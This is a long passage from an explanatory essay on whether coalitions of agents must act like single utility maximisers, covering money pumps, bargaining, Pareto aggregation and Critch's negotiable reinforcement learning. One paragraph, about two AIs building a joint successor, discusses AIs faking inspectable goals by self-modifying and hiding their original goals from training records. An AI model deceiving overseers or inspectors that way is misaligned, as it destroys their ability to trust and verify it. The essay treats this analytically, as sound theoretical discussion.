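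Leaving out the details that people consider unimportant would make inconsistency possible again, but Ngo points out that no theorem determines which details those are. Snapshots also exclude some sensible goals. An author may want to write a book that somebody reads every year for the next thousand years, but no single moment need contain enough information to settle whether that happened. A musician may want to play a whole song, not just the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. Ngo later noted that he was no longer confident his two definitions were useful, though he stood by his general argument. He recommends replacing formal consistency, as a way of predicting behaviour, with Shah's looser and openly subjective idea of "goal-directedness".

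The author and the musician show that a utility function may legitimately refer to the past, and a coalition's function may need to. Ziz suggests that Trent might alternate between pursuing apples and pursuing berries. If his members take turns spending the whole budget, the only fact about the past that a fitting function needs is whose turn came last, and it gives a point for each purchase made in turn. An observer who knows that fact can predict all the later purchases, and a single purchase out of turn would prove the observer wrong. But no purchase could count against a function that somebody builds afterwards from the complete history.

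*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, accepts that anything can be modelled as a maximiser and asks when doing so is a good idea. It argues that if modelling a thing this way is a good idea for someone, the thing's behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to that person. Shah's own example is a robot that twitches without trying to maximise its twitching. "It twitches" is shorter than any utility function for the robot and predicts just as much. The same comparison is a problem for Trent's defender, because a Cobb–Douglas function of purchases is no shorter than "half the money on each fruit", and where the two disagree, as they did over the box of apples, the plain description is right.

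### The last apple, and a rule in place of a richer outcome

Philosophers and economists have argued about the same problem in the choices of a single person. In Sen's version of Erna's story, the fuller basket holds a second apple instead of an orange. The guest politely leaves the last apple but would take one of two. Sen considers these choices consistent, though an observer would have to know about table manners to see that.

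Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, distinguish this from another of Sen's cases, in which a distant acquaintance invites someone to tea. The person would accept, but would stay at home if the acquaintance offered cocaine as well, having learned something about the host from the longer menu. Tea in a house where people take cocaine is a different prospect from tea in a house where they presumably don't, and the person may rank these prospects in the same order throughout. A coalition could produce such a reversal if it learned something about the fruit from an extra item in the shop. Trent's reversals can't arise this way, because he knows exactly what he will get each time.

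Bossert and Suzumura propose handling the apple example with a separate list of forbidden choices instead of redescribing the outcomes. Each entry pairs a menu with an option that good manners prohibit on that menu. The guest's choice then has to be at least as good as every option that remains. The guest can always prefer an apple to nothing, because the rule "do not take the last one" explains why the guest leaves the last apple.

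The method works well for the fixed split. Suppose the norm forbids Trent from spending more than half his budget on either fruit. No permitted purchase gives him more apples or more berries than an equal split, so among permitted purchases the equal split maximises any function that rises with both totals, such as the sum a + b or the product ab. The box of apples causes no trouble because the norm forbids buying it.

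The norm fully explains how Trent divides his money, and the utility function adds only that he prefers more fruit to less. The method could also fit any other behaviour, because a norm could forbid everything except what the coalition buys. Bossert and Suzumura require only that the norm leave at least one option on every menu, and they don't suggest that every such norm is desirable. But a written pact is public before anybody shops, so an observer who has read it can predict the purchases at new prices without pretending that the members care about anything except fruit.

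### Which differences justify a preference

The philosopher John Broome asks when two descriptions refer to different outcomes. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) retells his example of Maurice. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. And he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because turning down the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly. These preferences form a cycle, but it disappears if staying at home as a coward and staying at home without cowardice are different outcomes, the first at the bottom of his ranking and the second at the top.

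But the same move works for anybody. Filipović adds Herb, who wants only a high return on his shares. Herb prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is the alternative. If "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" counts as a separate outcome, Herb's preferences don't form a cycle either. Any cycle can be removed this way, so requiring transitivity would no longer rule out any preferences.

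In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome uses this point to argue that a popular view of rationality, that of the "moderate Humean", is unstable. A moderate Humean believes that no preference is irrational on its own but that some combinations are. To stop people from splitting outcomes into finer ones at will, someone has to say that certain differences don't justify a preference, which amounts to calling some single preferences irrational.

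Broome offers two ways to do it, which he thinks are equivalent. The first is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in something that makes it rational to prefer one. The second is to let people draw any distinctions they like, but require them to be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ in such a respect. For Broome, a preference is justified by a difference in how good the outcomes are, and cowardice, if it is real, makes staying at home worse.

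By this standard, an apple the coalition bought today and an apple already in the cupboard are the same outcome, because the apple lover values them equally and the berry lover cares about neither. Trent's reversals therefore still count as reversals. A broken promise to the other member is a more plausible candidate for a difference between outcomes, since many people would say that it makes an outcome worse in itself.

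Filipović objects that nobody can apply the standard without already knowing the answer. In his variation, Maurice stays at home and watches a documentary about mountains, and he feels silly because he has just turned down the real ones. If feeling silly justifies a preference, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred doesn't. If feeling silly doesn't justify one, Maurice can fairly ask why he should ignore something that matters to him. To apply the standard, Broome would need a list of the feelings that can rationally justify a preference.

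James Dreier wants to keep the Humean view, and in *Rational preference* (1996) he hopes that decision theory can play a large part in it. To judge whether Maurice's preferences are rational, Dreier would ask him whether he cares about the relation between the option he takes and the one he turns down. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) quotes this question. On this view, if Maurice hadn't noticed the cycle, or had noticed it and didn't care, his preferences are irrational after all.

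Dreier checks the answer with comparisons that could never be real choices. Maurice has to compare mountaineering with the kind of staying at home that involves no cowardice because Rome is the only alternative. If he prefers that kind of staying at home, his ranking is consistent.

Mamou replies with the example of Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for other reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home, and she likes Rome even more. But she chooses home over Rome because being in Italy when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. She still prefers the mountains to home when cowardice is not a factor, so she fails the test that Maurice passes, although her reasons seem no worse than his. Testing every pair would catch her case, but Mamou thinks this asks too much of people. Filipović adds that Herb could pass just by having the right hypothetical preferences,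 and his choices would still form a cycle.

Dreier's question is easier to put to Trent's members than to Maurice. The two members can compare the totals from Trent's first reversal, (1, 1) and (1.5, 0.5), and how he reached each. The apple lover prefers the second because it contains more apples, and the berry lover prefers the first because it contains more berries. Neither would change their mind if told what Trent started with or what else he could have bought. A richer description of the outcome would therefore attribute to Trent a concern that neither member has.

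Mamou's solution is to include everything relevant to the agent in the description before applying decision theory, and to have a separate theory settle what is relevant. Filipović doubts that any such theory can succeed. He argues that if the agents decide what is relevant, Herb counts as rational, and if somebody else decides, rationality requires more than consistency. He would leave the outcomes as they are and accept that transitivity is required only in some domains of choice.

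That may be the right conclusion about Maurice, whose choices are the main evidence of what he cares about. A coalition offers more evidence, because its members have their own goals, which an observer can learn separately from what the coalition buys. Those goals supply a standard from outside the coalition's choices, as Sen requires, and nobody has to decide first which goals are good. The standard would miss anything that a group cares about but none of its members does, but the apple lover and the berry lover want a coalition only to get fruit.

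### Members who care how the money is divided

Trent's defender can answer that real people aren't like this. Two housemates who share a budget may each dislike seeing more money go to one of them than to the other. Suppose each still wants as much of their own fruit as possible, but also loses c/2 units of utility for every dollar by which spending on one fruit exceeds spending on the other. Adding their utilities gives

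a + b − c × (difference in spending)

This is an ordinary equally weighted sum. It must refer to the act of spending to represent both members accurately, because both care about that act. It also fits purchases that no function of the totals could explain. If apples cost 25 cents and berries cost $1, moving a dollar from berries to apples buys three more pieces of fruit and widens the difference in spending by $2, so the housemates keep to an equal split as long as 2c is more than 3, whatever is already in the cupboard.

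But the housemates won't keep to an equal split at every price. In Trent's shop a dollar buys 2,000 apples or two berries, so moving a dollar from berries to apples brings in 1,998 more pieces of fruit. An equal split is still best only if c is above 999. Whatever the value of c, they would abandon the equal split at some price, and their behaviour at that price would reveal how much they care about equality. Trent keeps his fixed split at every price. To match him, the housemates would have to give equal spending absolute priority over any amount of fruit. Some people may feel that way about a promise, but it is a far stronger commitment than a liking for fairness.

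The kind of fairness the housemates care about also matters. Suppose someone gives them a hundred apples. If they want equal spending, the gift gives the berry lover no claim to compensation. But if they want equal amounts of fruit, they will compensate the berry lover by spending the next budget on berries. A defender who says only that the housemates "care about fairness" could explain either purchase afterwards.

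*What We Choose, What We Prefer*, an article in the journal Synthese, requires any account of options to leave people able to violate the axioms of rational choice. The housemates' function meets this requirement once someone has measured c, because it then predicts what they will buy at new prices without anyone having to work through their negotiations again. Together with the members' agreement that the division of the money matters to them, this is enough to show that the function is not gerrymandered. A function over whole histories meets neither requirement when its builder knows only that it must match whatever happens.

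As long as each fruit has a single price, the function of current purchases predicts from one number what the coalition will buy, which is all a shopkeeper needs to decide how many apples to stock. But the members can't use it as the goal of a merged maximiser, because they want fruit, and an agent that valued only today's purchases would turn down the neighbour's hundred apples to save a cent.

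## What the fixed split costs its members

A merged maximiser would need a goal stated in fruit, and *Treaties vs Fusion* points out that both members could gain by building one. Suppose Trent doesn't yet know whether apples or berries will be cheap, and the two are equally likely. His dollar will buy 2,000 of the cheap fruit or two of the other. Under the fixed split, each member gets 1,000 of its fruit if that fruit is cheap and one if it isn't, for an average of 500.5. A merged maximiser of apples plus berries spends the whole dollar on the cheap fruit, so each member gets either 2,000 or nothing, for an average of 1,000.

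The members stop agreeing once they learn the prices. If apples turn out to be cheap, the berry lover gets nothing from the merged maximiser but would have had one berry from the split. Mongin and Pivato (2018) distinguish two versions of the principle that a group should respect its members' unanimous preferences. The ex ante version applies to preferences before the uncertainty is resolved and supports merging here, while the ex post version applies to preferences afterwards and supports neither arrangement.

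Ziz recommends the calculation to anyone who takes seriously the idea of a veil of ignorance, which asks what people would choose if they didn't know whose position they would occupy. The members need very little ignorance, though. Even if the berry lover were 99 per cent sure that apples would be the cheap fruit, it would expect 20 berries from the merged maximiser and about 11 from the fixed split. It prefers the split only if the odds against cheap berries are longer than 1,000 to 1. (All this assumes that each further fruit is worth as much as the last. A member who badly needed one fruit and cared little about more would keep the split, which guarantees one.)

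The members can get the same gain from Nash's rule if they bargain early enough. Suppose they would get nothing without a deal. If they bargain after seeing the prices, the rule divides the dollar equally. If they bargain beforehand over what to buy at each set of prices, they maximise the product of their expected gains, at 1,000 × 1,000, by always buying the cheap fruit. A weighted sum with constant weights favours the same purchases whether they decide before or after seeing the prices. Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proved that a social choice rule must be utilitarian if it is Pareto optimal and meets a linearity condition, which he interprets in terms of this kind of timing.

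### Two market days

The fixed split can also waste fruit when there is no uncertainty. Suppose the coalition has $2 to spend on each of two days, and everybody knows the prices in advance.

| Plan | Day 1: apples $1, berries $2 | Day 2: apples $2, berries $1 | Totals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Split each day's money equally | 1 apple, 0.5 berries | 0.5 apples, 1 berry | 1.5 of each |
| Buy only the cheap fruit | 2 apples | 2 berries | 2 of each |

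Both members do better under the second plan. But on each day, no other way of spending that day's $2 would help one member without hurting the other, so an observer who checked one day at a time would find nothing wrong.

The function of current purchases, which predicted Trent's shopping well, ranks the plan that both members prefer below the one that both would like to abandon. With equal bargaining power, the function is the square root of apples times berries. It is about 0.71 on each day of the equal split and zero on each day of the other plan, because the coalition then buys only one kind of fruit each day.

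A utility function over totals doesn't prevent waste either, unless the coalition looks ahead. Suppose it maximises the product of its total apples and total berries, but chooses each day's purchases without considering the next day. On the first day it buys 1 apple and half a berry. On the second it spends 25 cents on apples and $1.75 on berries, and ends up with 1.125 apples and 2.25 berries. It could have had 1.25 apples and 2.375 berries by buying more apples on the first day and only berries on the second.

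If both fruits cost $1 on both days, the fixed split wastes nothing, because every way of spending the money buys four pieces of fruit. Trent's first reversal, between (1, 1) and (1.5, 0.5), happened at those prices, so his lack of an informative utility function over totals doesn't in itself waste anything. The loss appears when relative prices change. Even then, no plan can get a member who already controls half of every budget more than twice as much fruit, because that is what all the money would buy. Ziz's example comes close to that limit.

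The two could keep their equal shares and still avoid the waste by lending to each other. The apple lover borrows the berry lover's dollar on the first day and repays it on the second, which gives them two of each fruit. But they have to remember the debt, whereas a merged agent can make trade-offs "without keeping score", which Ziz counts as an advantage of merging. The berry lover also risks not being repaid. If the apple lover insists on half of the second day's money, it gets 2.5 apples and leaves the berry lover with one berry, instead of the 1.5 from an equal split.

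### Why a plan that wastes nothing maximises a weighted sum

A plan specifies what the coalition will buy in every circumstance. Let P be an undominated plan. For any plan that is worse than P for the apple lover, let g be the berry lover's gain per unit of expected utility that the apple lover loses. For any plan that is better than P for the apple lover, let l be the berry lover's loss per unit that the apple lover gains.

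No g can be larger than any l. If one were, the coalition could choose between those two plans by tossing a coin, biased so that the apple lover broke even on average. The berry lover would then gain on average, and P would be dominated after all.

So there is a number r that is at least as large as every g and no larger than any l. If the apple lover's utility has weight r and the berry lover's has weight 1, moving from P to a plan where the apple lover loses one unit changes the weighted sum by g − r, which is at most zero. Moving to a plan where the apple lover gains one unit changes it by r − l, which is also at most zero. A plan that leaves the apple lover's utility unchanged can't raise the berry lover's, because P is undominated. Therefore P maximises the weighted sum.

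On a graph of the members' expected utilities, r gives the slope of a supporting line, a line that passes through P and has no available point above it. The argument extends to any number of members.

In the two-day example, P gives two of each fruit. Buying only apples on both days would give one more apple but two fewer berries, so l is 2. Buying only berries would give one more berry but two fewer apples, so g is 1/2. P is the only best plan for any r strictly between 1/2 and 2. Unlike the division of the cakes, this compromise doesn't need a coin toss or a tie, because the price change puts a corner in the frontier. In Ziz's shop, r can be anything from 1/1,000 to 1,000, so the members could disagree widely about the weights and still want the same plan. No positive weights favour the equal split, because it gives only 1.5 of each fruit while P gives two.

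The proof relies on three conditions:

- The members can toss coins. If Trent must choose between four of each fruit, ten apples and ten berries, and can't toss a coin between the last two, four of each is undominated, yet no weights favour it.
- The members agree about probabilities. If they don't, each may judge the plan by different odds, and no single expected-utility maximiser need fit it.
- The members carry out the whole plan, including the parts that one of them will later regret.

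Some undominated plans maximise a weighted sum of the members' utilities only if one member's weight is zero. Suppose the apple lover's utility is √a and the berry lover's is √b, where a and b are the amounts of each fruit bought. Both fruits cost the same, and the shop sells any fraction of a fruit. Spending everything on apples is undominated. But if the berry lover has any positive weight, replacing a small enough amount of apple with berry raises the sum, so the maximiser buys some berries. Economists call such undominated plans improper, and *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) describes how they also cause problems when a group follows its members' wishes only approximately.

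A maximiser that gives berries no weight can waste money, because if the shop runs out of apples, it is indifferent between spending what is left on berries and throwing it away. In *Characterizing Pareto Optima*, Che, Kim and colleagues (2020) solve this problem with successive rounds. The planner maximises one weighted sum, then uses another to choose among the plans that tied, and continues until a final round in which everyone's weight is positive. They prove that an outcome is undominated if and only if it survives such a sequence, which needs no more rounds than there are members. They also show that one round with positive weights is enough when utilities rise in straight-line pieces, with constant or diminishing returns, and the set of options has flat sides. This covers the fruit lovers, who value each additional fruit as much as the last and face fixed prices.

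The theorem doesn't cover how the members reach their plan, and an observer can work out the weights only after they have chosen it. Suppose the coalition will shop only once and divides the money equally under Nash's rule. As in Trent's shop, this division maximises a weighted sum only if the weights match the prices, and then every other division gives the same total. The sum therefore can't explain why the members settled on half each, and at different prices an observer would have to infer different weights.

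This doesn't solve the problem with the fixed split, because the weights have to stay the same throughout a plan even when the coalition faces different prices within it, but Trent's purchases require the weights to change.

### Lies, broken promises and discounts

Richard Ngo's example of the ten cakes led to a dispute over whether members should accept a plan that may leave one of them with nothing. One reader replied that Alice and Bob should be happy to if they value each additional cake as much as the last, because a 50% chance of slightly more than twice as many cakes is then a good trade. The merged agent should give all the cake to whichever of them it can supply with more, just as Trent's replacement buys whichever fruit is cheap. Before they know who that will be, each expects more cake than an equal division would provide.

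Ngo agreed with all of this, but answered that the deal fails as soon as the bargaining is slightly less than ideal, partly because it rewards lying. Alice and Bob each have an incentive to exaggerate how hard they are to supply with cake, presumably because whoever seems harder to supply can demand a larger weight. More generally, the members may have to ask each other what they want, and a merged maximiser that relies on their answers works well only if those answers are honest.

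A small lie can do a lot of damage when the fruit lovers merge. Suppose the berry lover in Ziz's shop falsely claims that its first berry is worth 2,000 apples and every later berry is worth one apple. The merged maximiser then spends fifty cents on a single berry when apples are cheap, and still buys 2,000 berries when berries are cheap. The lie raises the berry lover's average from 1,000 berries to 1,000.5 and lowers the apple lover's from 1,000 apples to 500. A fixed split doesn't depend on how much a berry is worth to either of them, so neither can gain by lying about it.

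Another participant suggested that two AIs could build their successor together under joint inspection, much as Wei Dai had proposed. Ngo thinks this works only if an AI's program contains an explicit utility function that the other can read, not if the program is a neural network that nobody can interpret. Even a readable goal could be a bargaining trick, since an agent that claims to get very angry without cake might change itself to make the claim true and then pass the inspection. Dai replied that the AIs could look for each other's original goals in their training records. Ngo doubts that this would be reliable, because an agent clever enough to investigate would face one equally clever at hiding.

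Ngo saw that the loser of a coin toss is tempted to break the deal, and so is any member who learns that no more cake is coming. The strength of the temptation depends on how much that member could recover and whether the two will meet again. In Ziz's shop, the berry lover would gain one berry by demanding half the money on a day when apples are cheap. But if the members shop repeatedly and would return to the fixed split for good after a breach, it would then lose an average of 499.5 berries on every later trip. It should therefore keep the agreement unless there is almost no chance of another trip. In the two-day example, however, the apple lover has all its apples after the first day and nothing more to gain from cooperating.

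Ngo also worries about interference from outside. One of Alice's allies might sell pies to the coalition at a discount on condition that Alice eats them, and Bob's resources would then go towards feeding Alice. The fruit lovers face the same danger if a merged maximiser weights them equally. It buys only berries when they cost $1 and apples cost $1.01, but if a friend of the apple lover takes two cents off the price of apples, it spends the entire budget on apples. Under a fixed split, the same discount gets the apple lover a little more fruit and doesn't affect the berry lover.

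Another reader argued that two agents would always choose an undominated merger, since both prefer it to a dominated one. Ngo replied that a married couple's undominated arrangements might include one in which one spouse makes every decision while giving full weight to the other's wishes. The other spouse would refuse, because nothing would stop the decision-maker from later ignoring those wishes. People and countries therefore keep some power for themselves and accept some inefficiency. The fixed split looks more sensible in light of his argument than it does in Ziz's calculation. Each member gives up at most half of what they could have had and gets a guaranteed share that doesn't depend on the other's honesty.

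### Whether anyone can exploit the coalition

A money pump is a series of trades that someone willingly accepts but that leaves them with less than they had at the start. A person who prefers a to b, b to c and c to a can be made to pay a penny for each swap until they are back to the item they started with. Trent chooses inconsistently between totals, so it may seem that a trader could do the same to him.

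Whether anyone can pump Trent this way depends on how he decides about swaps, because the fixed split covers only spending. Suppose either member can veto any exchange of fruit they already own. The apple lover then blocks any swap that would reduce the number of apples, and the berry lover does the same for berries. No series of swaps can leave Trent with fewer of either fruit, so nobody can pump him.

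John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agents, described coalitions of this kind in *Why Subagents?* (2019). In his example, one member of a committee wants pepperoni on a pizza, the other wants mushrooms, and any change needs the consent of both, so they keep whichever pizza they already have. The committee's preferences are incomplete, because it neither ranks the two pizzas nor is indifferent between them. Wentworth showed that any preferences without cycles over a finite number of options can be represented by a committee of utility maximisers who must all agree. He concluded that a system can be safe from exploitation without having a utility function.

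Trent's reversals are compatible with such a committee. It ranks one total above another only if no member loses by the change, so it doesn't rank (1, 1) against (1.5, 0.5). It can therefore choose each of them on different occasions without violating either member's veto. Any function that increases with the amount of each fruit is consistent with every ranking the committee makes. Wentworth calls this a weak utility function, and it can't be used to predict what the committee does when its members disagree.

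A coalition without vetoes needs some other protection against a series of swaps that leaves it worse off. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) describes two bundles that an agent might be unable to rank: 3 apples and 4 oranges, and 1 apple and 7 oranges. Suppose the fruits are apples and berries instead, and the coalition accepts any swap that it doesn't consider worse. It trades 3 apples and 4 berries for 1 apple and 7 berries, then trades those for 2 apples and 4 berries. It now has one fewer apple than it started with and the same number of berries.

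Elliott Thornley argues that this loss is easy to avoid. The coalition can adopt a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. It then refuses the second swap, which doesn't go against any of its preferences because it didn't prefer 2 apples and 4 berries to what it had.

Thornley was replying to arguments like Yudkowsky's, that advanced AIs will maximise expected utility because anything else is wasteful. People who argue this way often cite "coherence theorems", which supposedly show that any other agent is liable to follow dominated plans. In 2023 Thornley went through these theorems and found that none of them proves the claim. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem isn't about dominated plans, and the complete class theorem, which is, assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

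The supporting-line theorem doesn't fill this gap for agents in general, because it assumes a coalition whose members already maximise expected utility. It has little bearing on a single agent whose preferences are incomplete for some other reason.

### Contracts in place of vetoes

A committee that nobody can money-pump may still pass up something all its members want. Wentworth changed his mind about committees after a debate retold in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argue that members with vetoes have a reason to sign contracts that turn the committee into a utility maximiser.

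Their example is a pizza that John and David must share. Strangers offer to replace it with other pizzas, and either of them can refuse. These are the utilities of the three toppings that matter:

| | John | David |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they have mushroom, John vetoes a change to anchovy, and if they have anchovy, David vetoes a change to pepperoni. As with Schenone's traveller, no utility function can represent both refusals as ties, because pepperoni and mushroom would then have to tie as well.

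Suppose John and David are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy. Somebody then offers them anchovy if they have mushroom, or pepperoni if they have anchovy. With vetoes, they keep what they have, and John's expected utility is 1.5 and David's is 2. If they contract in advance to give up their vetoes, John's expected utility rises to 2 and David's to 2.5.

When one offer is rarer than the other, the exchange is less even. Suppose anchovy is offered only a quarter of the time, while pepperoni is always offered. Giving up both vetoes would now lower David's expected utility to 1.75. Wentworth and Lorell's solution is to choose at random which vetoes to drop. If John always gives up his veto and David gives up his with probability 1/4, they end up with anchovy as often as before, but an eighth of the total probability moves from mushroom to pepperoni. Each of them gains 0.125 in expected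 utility.

The same method works whenever a committee prefers B to A but can't rank C against either. A contract can leave the probability of C unchanged and move some probability from A to B. When no such trio is left, any options the committee still can't rank can be treated as ties, and the committee has a utility function. *Why Not Subagents?* concludes that only a utility maximiser has nothing more to gain from contracts of this kind.

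The argument works only if John and David agree about how often each offer will come. As Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge, it also makes the two agents oddly short-sighted, because the agents think about the future when they sign the contract but not when they respond to an offer. Readers added that contracts cost money to write and that some of the necessary trades may never be possible. One cited the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that a buyer and a seller with private valuations can't in general be sure of completing every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy.

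Thornley objected, in the discussion under *Why Not Subagents?*, that members can get the gains without completing their preferences, by rejecting any series of trades if another available series is at least as good for every member and better for one. If John and David know that pepperoni will be on offer after anchovy, they accept anchovy and then trade it for pepperoni. Wentworth replied that people seldom know which offers are coming. Thornley answered that members can apply the rule by treating an uncertain future as a lottery. In the pizza example, accepting anchovy with a 60 per cent chance of a later offer of pepperoni gives John an expected utility of 2.2 and David 2.4, so both should accept. If the chance is only 40 per cent, John expects 1.8, less than the 2 he gets from mushroom, and the rule permits either choice.

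The two positions differ less than they seem to when the agent is a coalition. Suppose John and David apply Thornley's rule before the evening starts, choosing between whole plans that cover both pizzas they might begin with. The rule rejects the plan of keeping both vetoes, because dropping them is better for both men. Any surviving plan is undominated, so if they agree on the odds and can toss coins, it maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. The rule doesn't choose the weights, and the couple could settle on different ones for another evening. But if they could have foreseen both evenings and planned them together, using different weights would usually have missed some possible gain, as Trent's did over two market days.

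Wentworth and Lorell point out that somebody else could be paid to arrange such a contract if the coalition doesn't write one itself. Over the two market days, a trader could take the fruit lovers' $4, buy two apples and two berries while each was cheap, deliver 1.6 of each and keep the rest. Both members would get more than from their equal split, and the trader would keep most of what that split had been wasting. The trader's main difficulty would be persuading the berry lover to hand over its first dollar on a day when the trader was buying only apples.

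## Different beliefs, different patience and weights that depend on history

The proof that an undominated plan maximises a weighted sum assumed that the members agree about probabilities. Suppose instead that the apple lover thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 80 per cent, and the berry lover thinks it is 20 per cent. A merged maximiser would have to use one probability, and no number will satisfy them both.

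### No probability suits both members

Suppose the coalition can choose between an apple if it rains and an 80 per cent chance of an apple from a lottery wheel that both members trust. The apple lover thinks rain is 80 per cent likely and is indifferent. The berry lover doesn't care about apples, so a group that respects unanimity must be indifferent too. If r is the group's probability of rain and v is its utility for an apple, then rv = 0.8v. Suppose the next choice is between a berry if it rains and a 20 per cent chance of a berry from the wheel. The berry lover thinks rain is 20 per cent likely, so both members are indifferent again, and rw = 0.2w, where w is the group's utility for a berry. Since r can't be both 0.8 and 0.2, either v or w is zero, and the group ignores one of its members.

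The economist Philippe Mongin proved a general version of this result in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1995). For two members, Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* gives these conditions:

- Both members and the group maximise expected utility, each with their own probabilities.
- The value of an outcome doesn't depend on which event brings it about.
- The members' probabilities differ, and their utilities are neither the same nor exactly opposed once the scales are matched.

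A group that follows every unanimous strict preference must then adopt one member's probabilities and utilities. If it must also prefer whatever is better for one member and worse for none, there is no solution, because a group that copies the apple lover is indifferent to a free berry that would benefit the other member. In larger groups, one member must still determine both the group's probabilities and its utilities if no member's probabilities are a weighted sum of the others' and no member's utilities are either.

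A group can give every member positive weight in slightly more cases when members are unsure of the odds. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) cites an earlier finding that if each member considers a range of probabilities possible, the ranges must overlap for everyone to have positive weight. The paper shows that if members also find some probabilities more plausible than others, they must share a most plausible one. Ranges of 50 to 80 per cent and 20 to 60 per cent overlap, but one member still gets no weight if their best guesses are 70 and 40 per cent.

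### Unanimity for opposite reasons

Peitler and Schlag divide the ways around Mongin's theorem into those that require less rationality of the group and those that weaken the requirement that it follow unanimous preferences. In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2004), Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler argue for the second kind with the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each gets a utility of 1 from winning, 0 from no duel and −5 from losing, and each is at least 85 per cent sure that he will win. At 85 per cent, fighting has an expected utility of 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.1, so both prefer to fight. But they can't both be right about the odds, and if they agreed on the odds, at least one would back out.

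Mongin called this spurious unanimity in an essay he wrote in 1997, *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015). In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour. Some dislike the old way of life and expect the bridge to end it. The others love the old way of life and expect the bridge not to change it. Mongin concludes that their agreement gives an outside funder no reason to build it.

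Gilboa and colleagues therefore require the group to follow its members only when they all agree on the odds of each outcome and are all indifferent between the options. This excludes the bets on rain that led to the contradiction. They prove that a group meets this weaker condition exactly when its utility is a weighted combination of its members' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted combination of theirs. With equal weights, the fruit lovers' merged maximiser would put the chance of rain at 50 per cent and maximise the expected value of a + b.

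Averaging probabilities can go wrong when members have private evidence. Mongin shows this with an urn that holds many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball in secret and put it back. Both then report that the total number of white balls drawn is probably odd. Each must have drawn a white ball and thought the other had probably drawn a black one. The total is therefore two, but an observer who averaged their opinions would conclude that it is probably odd. The problem disappears if they hear each other's reports, because each can then work out what the other drew.

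### Weights that follow the better forecaster

A coalition with averaged beliefs can also refuse something that all its members want. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) describes a robot that will divide a cake between its owners, Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake and 20 from half. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green, though neither cares about the colour. If Alice gets the whole cake when it is red and Bob gets it when it is green, each expects a utility of 27, so both prefer this to half each. With averaged beliefs and equal weights, the robot would cut the cake in half, because two halves give a total utility of 40 and a whole cake gives only 30.

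No other fixed weights on Alice's and Bob's utilities would make the robot carry out the bet. If Alice has more than two thirds of the total weight, the robot always gives her the cake, and if she has less than a third, it always gives the cake to Bob. Between those weights, it cuts the cake in half. At exactly two thirds, it is indifferent between halves and giving Alice everything, so it could choose between them based on the colour, but Bob would never expect more than 20.

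The solution is to calculate each member's expected utility with that member's own probabilities before adding. For the fruit lovers with equal weights, a plan's value is then

½ × (0.8 × apples if it rains + 0.2 × apples if it's dry) + ½ × (0.2 × berries if it rains + 0.8 × berries if it's dry)

Once it has rained, only the rain terms matter. An apple now counts for 0.8 and a berry for 0.2, so the weights, which started equal, are now 4 to 1. After a dry day they would be 1 to 4. In general, each member's weight becomes their starting weight times the probability they had given to everything observed so far. If each member's forecast is the same every day, whatever happened before, a second day of rain makes the weights 16 to 1, while a dry second day makes them equal again. Bayes' rule shifts confidence between two rival hypotheses in the same way. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*,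 a blog post on bargaining, describes the arrangement as a bet in which the stakes are the weights.

The coalition is still maximising one thing. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) proves that the theorem about undominated plans still holds when the members calculate their expected utilities this way, with weights that stay constant over the whole plan. The weights seem to change only when somebody looks at what remains to be decided after an observation. Critch also shows that the plan would be best for a single agent with an odd belief. In the fruit lovers' case, the agent would believe that a hidden coin toss had put it either in a world where the apple lover is right about the weather and only apples matter, or in one where the berry lover is right and only berries matter. Rain would be evidence that it is in the world where only apples matter.

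With $10 and both fruits at $1, the coalition buys ten apples after rain and ten berries after a dry day, so an observer who recorded only purchases would see its choice reverse. Each member expects eight fruits from this plan but would get only five from an equal split. A utility function that fits both purchases has to depend on the weather, which neither member cares about.

This also explains how the coalition avoids Mongin's impossibility result, which assumed that the value of an outcome doesn't depend on the event that brings it about. Mongin considered dropping this assumption but thought that gave up too much, because nobody could then infer the group's beliefs from its choices. For example, the fruit lovers' plan fits a coalition that thinks rain is 50 per cent likely and values apples four times as much as berries when it rains, but it fits equally well with one that thinks rain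 is 80 per cent likely and values the two fruits differently in each kind of weather.

The result assumes that the members know each other's beliefs and still disagree, which Critch calls a critical assumption. Otherwise the apple lover should treat the berry lover's doubts about rain as evidence, just as the two people in the urn example should treat each other's reports.

Even a settled disagreement may be a poor reason to bet. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) accept trade based on different tastes, because tastes can't be wrong, but point out that trade based on incompatible beliefs may mean that somebody is mistaken. They count a change as an improvement only if everyone prefers it and would also prefer it under some single shared belief. The cake bet fails this test because Alice would accept it only if she thought red was more than two thirds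 likely, and Bob only if he thought it was less than one third likely. Merging to buy whichever fruit turns out cheap passes, because both members expect to gain if they think the two prices are equally likely.

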